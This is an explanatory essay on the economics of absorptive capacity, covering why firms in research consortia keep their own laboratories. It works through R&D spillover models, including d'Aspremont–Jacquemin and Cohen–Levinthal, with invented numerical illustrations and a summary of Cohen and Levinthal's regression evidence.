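# Absorptive capacity and why firms in research consortia keep their own laboratories

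## Why is it odd that firms sharing research costs keep their own laboratories?

Absorptive capacity is a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, absorb it and apply it commercially. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal brought the term into the study of individual firms in 1989. Leahy and Neary note in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy* (2007) that development economists already used it for the tendency of extra investment to become less productive as a country invests faster. Cohen and Levinthal argued that firms acquire the ability largely by doing their own research.

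If they were right, the idea would explain why competing firms that jointly fund a research programme and share the results commonly go on paying for research and development by their own staff. This looks wasteful only under a particular view of knowledge, which economists worked out around 1960.

### Knowledge as a public good

Economists call something a public good when many people can use it at once without using it up and it is hard to shut anyone out. Street lighting is the usual example. Richard Nelson in 1959 and Kenneth Arrow in 1962 treated research results as close to a public good.

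Arrow (1962) argues in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* that research is expensive and may fail, while passing on a finding is often nearly free. It would be efficient for everyone to use the finding at no charge, but then nobody would have a commercial reason to produce it. Arrow doubted that property rights could solve this problem. The first buyer of a piece of information can reproduce it for little or nothing and take the seller's market. Buyers also cannot judge what information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it without paying. A firm can instead keep the finding secret and use it itself, but using it in production reveals at least part of it, and employees who change jobs carry it to other firms.

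Patents help, but not enough. Arrow imagined that elaborate tests showed a metal could resist high heat. A complete patent system would have to charge everyone who later used that property, and every inventor who tested chemically related metals because of the discovery. Actual patent law covers far less. He concluded that private firms will do too little research, and that the shortfall will be worst in basic research, whose results are used only in other research.

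Nelson's paper dealt with basic science. Nearly half a century later, in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) described both papers as viewing research in terms of "market failure", and he still held to most of his own. Basic research makes possible a range of later inventions that he described in the abstract as unpredictable but often large, so its results do most good when anyone may use them. He had originally assumed that nobody could patent basic findings, but the courts had since allowed a good deal of such patenting. He had also come to think it one-sided to explain universities and public laboratories only as remedies for market failure. Neither correction changes the premise that knowledge, once produced, costs others little to use.

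Research can earn much more for society than for the firm that does it. *R&D Cooperation and Competition* (Katz and Ordover, 1990) cites estimates by Bernstein and Nadiri for American industry in 1981. The return to society was roughly double the return to the firm in chemicals and in non-electrical machinery, and about ten times as high in scientific instruments. These estimates rest on many assumptions, so the factor of ten is perhaps better read as a sign of a large gap than as a precise measurement.

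### What leaks do to the incentive

A spillover is knowledge from one firm's research that becomes available to others without full payment. The share that leaks, β, runs from 0, where rivals get nothing, to 1, where they get everything.

Katz and Ordover set out two ways in which, on the traditional view, leaks of research findings discourage research. A firm earns less from what it finds, and it loses less by finding nothing because it can use what other firms find. If those firms sell in the same market, part of the benefit of its research spending also goes to its competitors.

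Governments can respond with subsidies or stronger patents, and both have drawbacks. According to official figures quoted by Katz and Ordover, the US federal government paid 47 percent of the $124.9 billion spent on private research in fiscal 1988. Subsidies do nothing to spread the results, however, and they give firms a reason to count production workers as researchers. Stronger patents raise the reward for inventing, but they also let the owner charge for knowledge that costs almost nothing to share. The remaining option is to get firms to agree among themselves before the research begins.

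### Research joint ventures and consortia

In a research joint venture, firms set research budgets together, share results, or both, while still competing in the product market. Some ventures are separate companies that the members own jointly. In others, the members simply promise to license their future patents to each other for free. A research consortium is a research joint venture with several members and usually a common programme or laboratory. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) names the ones people had in mind at the time: the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) in the United States, the Very Large-Scale Integration (VLSI) programme in Japan and the ESPRIT programme in Europe.

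Under the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, firms that notified the U.S. antitrust authorities of a joint research agreement no longer risked having a court condemn it automatically or award triple damages against them.

The case for such ventures follows from Arrow's problem. Members commit their money before there are any results, so no member can wait for the results to leak and use them without paying. Members also consider the benefit to one another when deciding how much to contribute, which economists call internalising the spillover. They share costs too. If several members would have run the same project, they can run it once, and if they keep separate projects, they can at least divide up the field.

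Katz and Ordover lay out this case but call it simple-minded. When the members are rivals, one firm's research can hurt the others, and a venture that takes this harm into account will do less research than its members would have done separately. Firms outside a venture can also share results by licensing them, so it is not always fair to compare a venture with firms that share nothing. Katz (1986) had found in *An Analysis of Cooperative Research and Development* that an industry-wide agreement tends to benefit society when competition in the product market is weak, leaks would occur anyway, members can in practice share results, and the subject is closer to basic research than to development.

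### The model with the 0.5 threshold

How the good and the bad effects balance is a question for a model, and the one that most later work builds on comes from d'Aspremont and Jacquemin. Two firms make the same product. In the first stage each chooses an amount of research, x. In the second stage each sees what the other has done and chooses how much to produce. Research lowers the cost of making a unit:

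unit cost of firm 1 = A − x₁ − βx₂

Here A is the unit cost before any research, x₁ is firm 1's research and x₂ is firm 2's. Firm 2's cost has the same form with the subscripts swapped. Research has diminishing returns, so doing twice as much costs four times as much.

The two economists solved this game first with each firm choosing its own amount of research, then with the firms choosing both amounts together to maximise their joint profit while still competing on output. Cooperation raises research when β is above 0.5 and lowers it when β is below 0.5.

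The threshold comes from the effect of firm 1's research on firm 2. An extra unit of research cuts firm 1's cost by 1 and firm 2's cost by β. In this market, a firm's output responds twice as strongly to its own cost as to its rival's, and in the opposite direction. Firm 2 therefore gains in proportion to 2β from its own lower cost and loses in proportion to 1 from firm 1's. The net effect is proportional to 2β − 1, which is positive only when β exceeds one half. Firms ignore this effect when they decide separately but count it when they decide together, so together they do more research than they would separately if β is above one half, and less if it is below.

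Some invented numbers give a feel for the size. Suppose that the highest price any buyer would pay is 9 above the initial unit cost, that the price falls by 1 for each unit sold, and that an amount of research x costs x². Solving the model then gives these amounts of research per firm:

| Share that leaks (β) | Budgets set separately | Budgets set jointly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.37 | 1.43 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
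| 0.8 | 1.58 | 2.81 |

As more research leaks out, firms working alone do less of it and firms in a venture do more. Output rises and falls with research, so the venture raises the two firms' total output from about 7.9 to 9.4 at β = 0.8 and lowers it from 7.9 to 7.1 at β = 0.2.

Customers therefore gain from joint research when leaks are large, so long as the firms still compete on sales. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin found that firms that also collude on output do even more research but produce less than in any other arrangement. Their erratum, published under the same title (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin 1990), corrected a comparison that the original article had reversed for small leaks. The corrected result is that when β is 0.4 or less, firms that compete at both stages come closest to the amount of research that would be best for society. According to Leahy and Neary, the danger is that research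 joint ventures partly substitute for collusion in the product market. They add that economists widely believe leaks are large enough for the good effect to outweigh the bad, and that American and European competition authorities tend to accept this view.

The people who built this small model called their analysis very partial. Still, the model made the case for joint research depend on β.

### The naive prediction

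d'Aspremont and Jacquemin opened their article with the expectation that they went on to upset, namely that firms which cooperate would spend less on research because they would stop duplicating one another's work. For large leaks their model gives the reverse. That settles how much research the partners do, on the model's assumptions, but not where they do it, and on this second matter the cost equation is less help than it looks. The two firms' results simply add up in it. Whatever firm 2 discovers is news to firm 1, so the model contains no duplicated work for a venture to cut. The steeply rising cost of research even makes two laboratories cheaper than one that does the work of both.

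The prediction that members will close their laboratories also assumes that their research overlaps. Suppose four firms each spend $10 million a year on the same problem. They form a consortium, split the $10 million annual cost of one shared laboratory equally, and each receive all of its results. Each firm now pays $2.5 million a year for what used to cost it $10 million. The erratum describes this sort of arrangement as the limiting case, β = 1, in which members communicate perfectly and make full use of what they hear, with integrated laboratories as an example. A result from the shared laboratory then lowers a member's costs exactly as much as a result from its own.

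A member that also continues its old programme spends $12.5 million. On this reasoning, the extra $10 million buys nothing, so the firm should close the overlapping laboratory or use it for problems that the consortium does not work on.

But members of consortia generally keep their laboratories. Economists have proposed explanations that each contradict a different part of the argument.

One explanation is scope. The agreements d'Aspremont and Jacquemin had in mind cover the "precompetitive" stage, in which companies share basic information and then compete to develop products. If the common programme stops there, much of a member's own research does not overlap with it, so joint and private research can coexist and may help each other. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* models two competing firms that do both kinds at once. In the model, sharing information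 within the venture also raises the value of private research, and joint research makes up between 20 and 80 percent of the total. These percentages are theoretical results, not measurements from real firms. Scope is surely part of the answer, but it does not explain why a member would have a laboratory working on the consortium's own subject.

Rivalry might explain why members keep their own laboratories. In the model, when β is below 0.5, the joint budget is smaller than either firm would like for itself, because each firm's research takes sales from the other. Each would profit by secretly doing more than it had agreed to, and a private laboratory is the obvious place to do it. Above 0.5, a member would rather do less than it agreed to. Rivalry alone is therefore a weak reason to repeat research that a well-run pool already does and shares. It is a better reason to keep some work out of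 the pool, since, as d'Aspremont and Jacquemin note, knowledge flows more freely between members of an agreement than between firms outside one.

The remaining explanation is absorption, which challenges the premise that Arrow and Nelson shared. Knowledge that is hard for one firm to keep to itself may still be costly for others to absorb, as Leahy and Neary summarise Cohen and Levinthal's work. *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth* (Aghion and Jaravel, 2015) states this in its strongest form, that a firm can exploit its competitors' findings only through its own research. The three explanations can all hold at once, but they differ on what happens to a firm that closes its laboratory. If scope or rivalry is the reason for keeping one, the firm loses the private results but still gets full value from the pool. If absorption is the reason, it also gets less from the pool for the same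 subscription.

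## Why does using outside research take research of one's own?

According to the absorption explanation, a firm that closes its laboratory would get less from the research it helps to pay for. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, explain this by starting with the psychology of learning. People take in new knowledge by connecting it to what they already know. Cohen and Levinthal argue that organisations do the same, and that a firm gains much of the prior knowledge it needs as a by-product of its own research. Psychologists had a good deal of evidence for the claim about people. The claim about organisations relies more on analogy, and the claim about research rests on a few studies of firms.

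### What a person has to know beforehand

Cohen and Levinthal rely on psychologists who hold that people store something new by linking it to concepts already in memory. The more concepts a person has, the easier it is to learn a related one. Peter Lindsay and Donald Norman gave the example of vocabulary in 1977. A word is only a label for a set of structures in memory, so someone who lacks the structures can hear the word many times without learning it. A person may also learn a fact but lack the background to use it.

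The most concrete evidence comes from studies of people learning to program. John Anderson, Robert Farrell and Ron Sauers (1984) compared students learning LISP as their first programming language with students who already knew Pascal. The Pascal students learned LISP much more effectively, partly because they better understood what various programming concepts meant. Peter Pirolli and Anderson (1985) found that almost all students wrote new programs by analogy with examples, and that their success depended on how well they understood why the examples worked.

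Students who already knew Pascal may also have had more aptitude for programming, and Cohen and Levinthal do not say whether the comparison allowed for that. The setting is a bigger limitation. Conrad and Anderson, in *The Process of Learning LISP*, describe research on skills as split between close studies of a few people talking through complex tasks and controlled experiments in which more people do simplified ones. In both, a researcher chooses the task, whereas an engineer in a firm first has to notice that somebody else's finding is worth learning. Cohen and Levinthal put recognising its value first in their definition. The LISP study is good evidence that background helps people understand new material, but it has little bearing on whether background helps them notice which material is worth learning.

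Psychologists also disagreed about why earlier learning helps. Some thought that people get better at learning itself. William Estes suggested in 1970 that they may already know more and have less left to learn. Cohen and Levinthal do not need to choose, since prior knowledge matters on both views. For a consortium member, any active laboratory would be enough if practice makes people better learners in general, but the member would need people working near the consortium's subject if what matters is knowledge close to the new material. Cohen and Levinthal's argument mostly follows the second view, since they hold that people learn best when new material relates to what they already know.

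Brief exposure will not supply the knowledge a firm needs to use outside research. Harry Harlow concluded from his experiments that if practice on one type of problem stops too early, little of the learning carries over to the next. Cohen and Levinthal add that solving problems and absorbing other people's solutions require much the same preparation. A consortium member therefore could not stay current just by sending its engineers to seminars. The engineers would have to work on related problems themselves.

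However, people can do that outside a research laboratory. Cohen and Levinthal say that firms also build absorptive capacity by manufacturing things and by sending staff for advanced technical training. They cite earlier work, including John Tilton's 1971 book on semiconductors and David Mowery's 1983 study of American manufacturing between 1900 and 1940, as showing that firms that do their own research are better at using outside information. This evidence is about firms, so it does not depend on an analogy with the mind. But good management could explain the link, if well-run firms both do more research and follow outside developments more closely.

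### Why one good reader is not enough

For a firm to use a finding, someone must notice and understand it, and then other people, perhaps in another department, must change a product or process because of it. A firm's absorptive capacity therefore depends on how its employees pass knowledge to one another as well as on what each of them can absorb.

Many firms rely on gatekeepers, employees who follow outside developments and translate them for their colleagues. Cohen and Levinthal's argument suggests that a consortium member probably could not replace its laboratory with one excellent scientist who attends meetings and reads the reports, because the scientist's colleagues would need enough background to follow the translation. If the knowledge is highly specialised, they may need a lot. When a technology is changing fast and nobody can tell in advance which part of the firm a discovery will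 affect, it is also better for a wide range of staff to have outside contacts than to rely on one gatekeeper.

Colleagues who share a technical vocabulary work together easily. But if everyone has the same expertise, they have less in common with outsiders and are less able to recognize the value of an unfamiliar idea. Cohen and Levinthal describe this as a trade-off between absorbing knowledge from inside the firm and from outside it. They suggest that extreme overlap in expertise produces the not-invented-here syndrome, in which a group resists ideas because they came from somewhere else.

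For *Investigating the Not Invented Here (NIH) Syndrome* (1982), Ralph Katz (not the Katz who wrote on research joint ventures) and Allen studied 50 project groups in one large laboratory. Performance rose until a group's tenure reached about a year and a half, then held steady, and had clearly declined by five years. They attributed the decline mainly to members communicating less with one another and with important outside sources. In his own paper on 50 project groups, *The Influence of Group Longevity on Project Communication and Project Performance* (1980), Katz measured a group's age by the average time its members had worked together. In a 1982 article of his own, he added that communication depended more on the mix of tenures in a group than on how long each engineer had been there.

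That last result is the best support in this part of the argument for treating a group as more than its members. But it concerns how much people talk, not how much outside knowledge they use. The mechanism is also uncertain. *An Empirical Test of the Not Invented Here (NIH) Syndrome* (Katz and Allen, 1980), an earlier version of the study, reports a common belief among engineers that a stable group comes to think it has a monopoly on knowledge in its field. Such a group could understand outsiders but does not bother to listen. Cohen and Levinthal suggest instead that the findings may arise because the group's specialised language makes outsiders harder to understand.

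A firm's own laboratory can become an obstacle to using outside research. Cohen and Levinthal recommend partial overlap, in which staff share enough knowledge to talk to each other but otherwise know different things. They cite the Japanese practice of moving research staff through marketing and manufacturing, often for several years at a time, and take the length of these postings as a sign that a superficial acquaintance with other departments is not enough. By the same argument for partial overlap, the staff of a member laboratory that exactly copied the consortium's work would understand its results easily but add few ideas about how to use them.

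Unlike an individual learner, a firm can hire someone who already knows the subject, so the comparison between the two is imperfect. Cohen and Levinthal reply that much of the necessary knowledge is specific to the firm and that new technical staff take a long time to become useful. Judging how far they are right requires evidence about hiring, which the psychology of learning does not provide.

### What makes outside knowledge hard to use

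The amount of in-house research that a firm needs depends on what it is trying to absorb. Cohen and Levinthal admit that it is difficult to list every relevant characteristic in advance, but they name several. Complex knowledge is harder to use, and so is tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people have not written down and perhaps could not. In a cumulative field, where each finding builds on the last, nobody can follow the latest result without understanding earlier ones. Keeping up with a fast-moving field takes more staff.

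The source of the knowledge matters as well. A university laboratory doing basic research is not working on any particular firm's problems, so the firm has to work out for itself how to use the results. A contract laboratory or an equipment supplier has usually done some of that work already. Cohen and Levinthal also expect a technique to spread faster when a manufacturer has built it entirely into a machine than when users need expertise of their own. They note that personal computers at first spread faster among people and firms with experience of larger computers, and that Pascal programmers took up software engineering practices more readily than Fortran programmers did. The programming example comes from a 1989 field study of the adoption of another language, Ada. Cohen and Levinthal both took part in that study, which is closer to working life than the LISP experiment.

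When outside knowledge is harder to learn, a firm with a given amount of research can use less of it, but each extra unit of research adds more to the firm's ability to use it. If anyone can use outside knowledge without special expertise, a firm's own research adds nothing to its absorptive capacity. In that case the naive prediction holds, and a consortium member can close its overlapping laboratory and lose nothing.

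It is not obvious how much research of their own the members of a typical consortium need to do to use its results. The programme has to suit several rival companies, so it probably does not fit any one of them exactly, and its researchers may report general results and leave each member to turn them into products. But the members work in the same industry and share most of its technical language, which makes the results easier to use. The need also depends on what the consortium delivers, since members need to do much less research to use a finished machine than to use scientific papers.

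Cohen and Levinthal arrived at this list more by reasoning than by testing. Their statistical work deals mainly with how leaks affect research spending. They could not observe difficulty directly, so they used the distinction between basic and applied science as a stand-in for how closely knowledge fits a firm's needs. They brought in the pace of a field only afterwards, to explain why computer science, which they had classed as applied, behaved more like a basic science. They did not separately test complexity, tacitness or cumulativeness.

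### How a firm gets locked out

Cohen and Levinthal argue that a firm that closes its laboratory in a fast-moving field may never reopen it. They call this lockout. First, researchers who know a field can tell which early advances are promising, so a firm without them may not realise that its low opinion of the field is out of date. Second, existing knowledge makes further knowledge easier to acquire, so a firm that has fallen behind must spend more to reach the same level.

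A hypothetical example can separate the two causes. Suppose a new technology has a 10 percent chance of working and would earn a firm $50 million if it did. A firm that has kept a research team in the field can enter for $8 million, while a firm that disbanded its team would need $20 million. Then a competitor demonstrates a prototype, and such prototypes are four times as likely to appear if a technology will work as if it won't.

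Researchers who understand the prototype raise their estimate from 10 to about 31 percent. Entry is now worth about $15 million to their firm, so it pays the $8 million to enter. The firm without researchers cannot interpret the prototype, so it still puts the chance at 10 percent, values entry at $5 million, and stays out. Even if a consultant then corrects its estimate, the firm stays out, because entry would be worth about $15 million to it but cost $20 million.

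Both decisions make sense given what the firm knows and what entry would cost. Cohen and Levinthal make the same point about some cases of the not-invented-here syndrome, which may look irrational only in hindsight. The damage may come from an earlier decision, perhaps reasonable at the time, to stop investing in the field.

In Cohen and Levinthal's extreme case, a locked-out firm may never use new knowledge in the field, however valuable. The higher cost of returning cannot produce this result alone. If the prize in the example were $100 million, a well-informed firm would value entry at about $31 million and pay the $20 million, but a firm that still put the odds at 10 percent would value it at only $10 million and stay out. Permanent lockout therefore depends on the firm misreading the signals. A consultant who can read them costs much less than a laboratory, but the firm has to suspect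 it is missing something before it will hire one. Cohen and Levinthal find it ironic that a firm already needs some absorptive capacity to judge what more of it would be worth.

Expertise can also shape a firm's ambitions. Cohen and Levinthal suggest that firms with strong expertise, such as Hewlett-Packard and Sony, set their goals by what the technology makes possible. Firms with less expertise look for something new only when profits or market share disappoint them, so they do little research and go on missing opportunities.

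*Fortune Favors the Prepared Firm* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1994) develops the argument about signals in a formal model. In the model, absorptive capacity helps a firm predict technological advances more accurately as well as exploit them. The paper first examines how a monopolist's past investment and uncertainty affect its later investment, and then how the entry of another firm changes an established firm's investment.

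Joglekar, Bohl and Hamburg (1997), in *Comments on “Fortune Favors the Prepared Firm”*, praised the idea but objected that the model leaves out a firm's ability to defend itself against a technology developed elsewhere. Without that, they argued, the model may explain why firms innovate, but not why they invest in absorptive capacity. They also found inconsistencies in the mathematics, particularly between how the firm maximises profit and how it estimates probabilities. In the same issue, Cohen and Levinthal, in *Reply to “Comments on ‘Fortune Favors the Prepared Firm’”*, conceded that some of their notation could have been clearer. They defended the monopoly case as a way to study path dependence, meaning the effect of earlier investments on later ones. They also pointed out that their critics never showed how a different method of updating beliefs would change the results.

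The objection about defence matters particularly for consortia because every member receives the same results. A firm may want researchers who can respond to what its rivals do with those results, even if it has no plans to use them itself.

The exchange was about whether the model is sound, but even a sound model would show only that lockout is possible. The examples from industry give little evidence that it happens. In 1987 Robert Reich complained that Monsanto's withdrawal from one kind of silicon manufacturing might be irreversible, because each generation of a technology builds on the one before, but this was a worry about the future. Cohen and Levinthal also point to the calculator industry, where a number of firms left when electronics replaced electromechanical parts. Those firms may have lacked the knowledge to adapt, as the theory predicts, but their factories and existing products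 had also lost much of their value. Better evidence would be a group of firms that stopped research in a field, with records of what they later believed about the field and what it cost the ones that returned.

### Joining a venture is only part of the cost

The 1990 article has just one paragraph on joint research, although its authors had written a technical report in 1987 called *Participation in cooperative research ventures and the cost of learning*. The paragraph tries to explain two observations by others. Albert Link, in a 1987 report to the National Science Foundation, found that cooperative ventures were more typical of industries with mature technologies than of fast-moving ones, contrary to the impression the popular press gave. David Mowery and Nathan Rosenberg observed in 1989 that ventures that began with both basic and applied aims came under growing pressure to concentrate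 on short-term work.

Cohen and Levinthal argue that members have to pay to use the results as well as to produce them. In a mature field the extra cost is low, so firms often start ventures there, and other ventures move toward such fields over time. To benefit from a venture in a fast-moving field, a member must be ready to invest in its own absorptive capacity as well as contribute to the venture. They direct this advice at people who promote cooperative research in fast-moving fields and might otherwise count only the cost of taking part.

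For the four firms that each paid $2.5 million a year towards a shared laboratory, membership therefore really costs $2.5 million plus the cost of whatever in-house research a firm needs to use the results. The argument doesn't imply that this research must cost the full $10 million a firm could save by closing its own laboratory. A smaller laboratory might be enough, but the 1990 article gives no way to calculate how small.

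Link's finding fits this explanation, but it also fits others. Rivals in a mature industry may have fewer secrets left to lose, so they might cooperate more readily even if absorbing the results took no effort. The drift towards short-term work could come from managers having to justify the subscription every year. Cohen and Levinthal claim only that absorption is at least part of the reason. According to *Collaborative R&D*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, American firms formed 575 research joint ventures between 1985 and 1994, most of them focused on production processes. These figures do not settle the matter, because a process can belong to a new technology or an old one.

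If this account of why ventures cluster in mature fields is right, members of the typical venture have the least need of their own laboratories to absorb outside research. That need should best explain why firms keep their laboratories in the less common ventures in fast-moving fields such as microelectronics, where MCC and the Japanese VLSI programme operated. Members of those ventures should continue substantial research on the consortium's own subject, while members of a venture in a mature technology should be able to cut overlapping work and still make full use of the results.

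## When do knowledge leaks make firms spend more on research?

The size of the laboratory a venture member needs depends on how much research it must do to learn from others. In *Innovation and Learning*, Cohen and Levinthal (1989) built a model in which a firm's research produces new findings and also makes the firm better at using other people's. The model led them to argue that leaks between rivals may increase the amount of research an industry does, contrary to part of what economists had believed since Arrow and Nelson.

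### The two jobs of research in one equation

The model adds up the technical knowledge that a firm can use, z:

z = x + γ(x, δ) × (βX + T)

Here x is the firm's own research and X is its rivals' research, of which a share β leaks out. T is knowledge from outside the industry, which comes from universities, government laboratories and suppliers. The absorbed share, γ, is the fraction of all this outside knowledge that the firm can use. It lies between 0 and 1, rises with x and falls with δ, the difficulty of absorption. Cohen and Levinthal used different symbols in 1989, including β for the difficulty of learning, which is δ here.

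If absorption is free, γ is 1, and without T the equation becomes z = x + βX, as in the model of d'Aspremont and Jacquemin. In the 1989 model, x also appears inside γ.

A firm's profit rises with its own knowledge and falls with its rivals'. Let v be the profit that a firm gains from one more unit of its own knowledge, and w the profit that it loses when a rival has one more unit. With a single rival, an extra unit of research earns the firm

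v × [1 + γₓ(βX + T)] − w × βγ

where γₓ is the rise in the firm's absorbed share from one more unit of research, and the final γ is the rival's absorbed share. The firm keeps adding research until this sum falls to the cost of a unit.

The 1 in the brackets is the new finding. The next term, γₓ(βX + T), is the extra outside knowledge that the firm can use because its laboratory is slightly better. The last term is the loss from helping the rival, which receives a share β of the new finding and can use a fraction γ of what it receives.

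The traditional view assumes that every firm absorbs all the knowledge that leaks, so γ is 1, γₓ is 0, and the expression reduces to v − wβ. Leaks can then only discourage research. If research also helps a firm to learn, β appears in the gain as well as in the loss, so leaks can also encourage research.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a firm that does x units of research can absorb a share γ = x/(x + 10) of outside knowledge, and 100 units of outside knowledge are available. A firm with x = 10 absorbs half, so it has 60 units in all, 10 of its own and 50 from outside. A small increase in its research adds knowledge at a rate of 3.5 units per unit of research, 1 from the new findings and 2.5 from better absorption.

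If this firm closes its laboratory, it has nothing, because it can't absorb the 100 units of outside knowledge that are still available. If absorption were free, it would have 110 units with the laboratory and 100 without it, so it would lose only 10 by closing. The prediction that consortium members will close their overlapping laboratories is therefore good when absorption is free, but very bad when a firm needs its own laboratory to absorb what others know.

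| Own research (x) | Absorbed share (γ) | Total knowledge (z) | Knowledge added per extra unit of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 11.0 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 38.3 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 60.0 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 86.7 | 2.1 |
| 40 | 0.80 | 120.0 | 1.4 |

The gain from extra research falls quickly, so a firm may need a laboratory but not a big one. Suppose a unit of research costs 1 and a unit of knowledge earns 0.5. A firm that absorbs everything for free gets back half of what it spends on research, so it does none. A firm that must do research to absorb outside knowledge continues until an extra unit of research adds just 2 units of knowledge, when x is about 22. It then uses about 68 percent of the outside knowledge and ignores the rest, because learning to use more would cost more than it would earn.

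This firm keeps a laboratory only to use what others know, since its own findings alone would not pay for it. But the laboratory's size depends entirely on the 10 in the formula, and nobody has measured that number for a real consortium.

### When the gain exceeds the loss

To add a rival to the illustration, suppose two firms each have x = 10, half of each firm's research leaks, and T is 95. The outside knowledge available to each is still 100, because the rival contributes 5. For each extra unit of research the firm does, half a unit leaks to the rival, which can use half of that, or 0.25 of a unit. The firm loses 0.25w from this and gains 2.5v from better absorption. The gain is larger unless each unit the rival gains costs the firm at least ten times what it earns from a unit of its own knowledge (w ≥ 10v).

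That comparison overstates the effect of leaks, because nearly all of the absorption gain comes from T, which would exist even if rivals leaked nothing. If only β rises, from 0.5 to 0.6, one more unit of the rival's knowledge becomes available, and an extra unit of research lets the firm use another 0.025 of it. The rival can also use another 0.05 of each unit that the firm produces. The larger leak therefore strengthens the firm's incentive only if 0.025v is more than 0.05w, meaning that the firm loses less than half as much from a rival's advance as it would earn from an equal advance of its own.

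Cohen and Levinthal identify three conditions that make leaks more likely to raise research spending. First, when learning is harder, γₓ rises and the rival's γ falls, so a leaked finding helps the rival less and research becomes more of a private good. Second, when there is more outside knowledge, the firm has more to gain from learning. Third, w is smaller when the firms are less interdependent, which they expect in more competitive markets and where customers respond strongly to lower prices. A rival's progress does more harm where only a few firms share the market.

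The model of d'Aspremont and Jacquemin falls on the boundary because it gives a firm's own cost twice the weight of its rival's, which makes w exactly half of v. With the absorbed share used in the illustration, leaks then encourage research if each firm does less than 10 units and discourage it if each does more.

### What happens when rivals react

This analysis takes the rival's research as given, but in a game each firm's choice affects the other's. Grünfeld (2001), in *Meet Me Halfway but don't Rush*, points out that Cohen and Levinthal could not solve the full game algebraically. They analysed its first-order effects and referred readers to a technical note whose numerical simulations supported the same conclusions.

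Grünfeld added absorptive capacity to d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's two-firm model. In his version, each firm gets a share of its rival's research for free, and that share grows as the firm does more research of its own. Firms do more research than they would if the share were fixed only when the market is small or the learning effect is weak. Otherwise, both do less. His explanation is that a firm's ability to learn gives its competitor a reason to do less research, which leaves less to learn from.

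The boundary in the illustration helps explain the role of market size. If no knowledge arrives for free, Grünfeld's formula has the same shape as x/(x + 10). Firms do more research in a larger market because the benefit applies to more sales. Once their research passes the boundary, each firm absorbs more than half of what the other leaks, and another unit of research helps the rival more than it helps the firm learn.

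Leahy and Neary caution that Grünfeld's formula does not always separate leaks from the ability to absorb them. Strengthening the learning effect in his model also increases the share of knowledge that crosses between the firms, so some of the fall in research may occur simply because larger leaks discourage it. Even so, his result is a good reason to read the 1989 claim narrowly. Leaks can raise research in a model with absorption, but they do not necessarily do so.

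### Trouble with the absorbed share

Leahy and Neary also criticize Cohen and Levinthal's formula for the absorbed share, which depends on the firm's own research and on the difficulty of absorption but not on how much there is to absorb. In the illustration, the firm with x = 10 uses half of the outside knowledge whether there are 100 units of it or 10,000. It is implausible that the same staff could take in 50 units in one case and 5,000 in the other. This also fits poorly with Cohen and Levinthal's own remark that keeping up with a faster-moving field takes a larger staff.

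Leahy and Neary base their own diagrams on a formula from Morton Kamien and Israel Zang, in which the share of outside knowledge a firm can use depends on its research relative to that of its rivals. As outside knowledge grows, a firm of a given size still benefits but uses a smaller fraction of it. Plentiful outside knowledge is therefore a weaker reason to do research than the 1989 equation implies.

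Leahy and Neary also question Cohen and Levinthal's assumption that the harder the learning, the more an extra unit of research adds to a firm's absorptive capacity. They accept this when learning is fairly easy, but it cannot be right when absorption is nearly impossible, because a laboratory that cannot help a firm absorb anything adds nothing to its capacity. The formula in the illustration, which belongs to a type that Leahy and Neary credit to Stephen Martin, avoids the problem. The next table keeps x at 10 and outside knowledge at 100 and replaces the 10 in x/(x + 10) with smaller and larger numbers.

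| Number in the formula | Absorbed share (γ) | Total knowledge (z) | Knowledge added per extra unit of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (absorption is free) | 1.00 | 110 | 1.0 |
| 2.5 | 0.80 | 90 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 60 | 3.5 |
| 40 | 0.20 | 30 | 2.6 |
| 990 (almost impossible) | 0.01 | 11 | 1.1 |

A consortium member gains most from its own laboratory when the consortium's results are moderately hard to absorb. It gains little when anyone can absorb them or when hardly anyone can. Harder learning therefore encourages research only if the learning is still feasible.

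Leaks also matter less in the model than one would expect from β alone. In the two-firm illustration, an extra unit of research adds 3.5 units to the firm's own knowledge and 0.25 to its rival's. The rival gains about 7 percent as much as the firm does, although half of the research leaks. Without any knowledge from outside the industry, it would gain 22 percent as much. Leahy and Neary prove for a wide class of formulas that costly absorption lowers the effective spillover and that more knowledge from outside the industry lowers it further. They conclude that this weakens the case for joint ventures.

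### The test on American manufacturers

To test the model, Cohen and Levinthal took business units' sales and research spending from the US Federal Trade Commission's Line of Business Program. Their information about technology came from a survey of industrial research laboratory managers by Richard Levin and colleagues. The sample covered 1,719 business units of 318 firms in 151 lines of business. The outcome was research intensity, the company-funded research spending of each unit as a percentage of its sales, from 1975 to 1977.

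About a quarter of the sample did no research in at least one year. Cohen and Levinthal therefore ran two versions of the regressions on the 1,302 units with research spending and a third on all 1,719, using a Tobit regression, which allows for the fact that spending cannot fall below zero.

Cohen and Levinthal used the distinction between basic and applied science as a proxy for how difficult outside knowledge is to learn. Managers had rated, on a seven-point scale, how relevant eleven fields of science were to technical progress in their line of business, and Cohen and Levinthal treated a higher rating as a sign of more useful outside knowledge. They classed biology, chemistry, mathematics and physics as basic and the other seven, such as metallurgy and materials science, as applied. Basic science is harder to use, so if firms do research partly to learn, their research spending should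 rise more with the relevance of a basic science than with that of an applied one.

Research spending rose more with the relevance of basic sciences than with that of applied sciences, except for computer science. When Cohen and Levinthal estimated one coefficient for all the basic fields and another for all the applied fields, they got 0.189 for basic science and −0.080 for applied science in the regression that corrects for uneven errors. When managers rated a basic field's relevance one point higher, research spending was higher by about 0.19 percent of sales. The gap between the two coefficients was statistically significant at the 1 percent level in all three estimation methods. The negative sign for applied science makes sense if a firm can use such knowledge instead of doing research itself.

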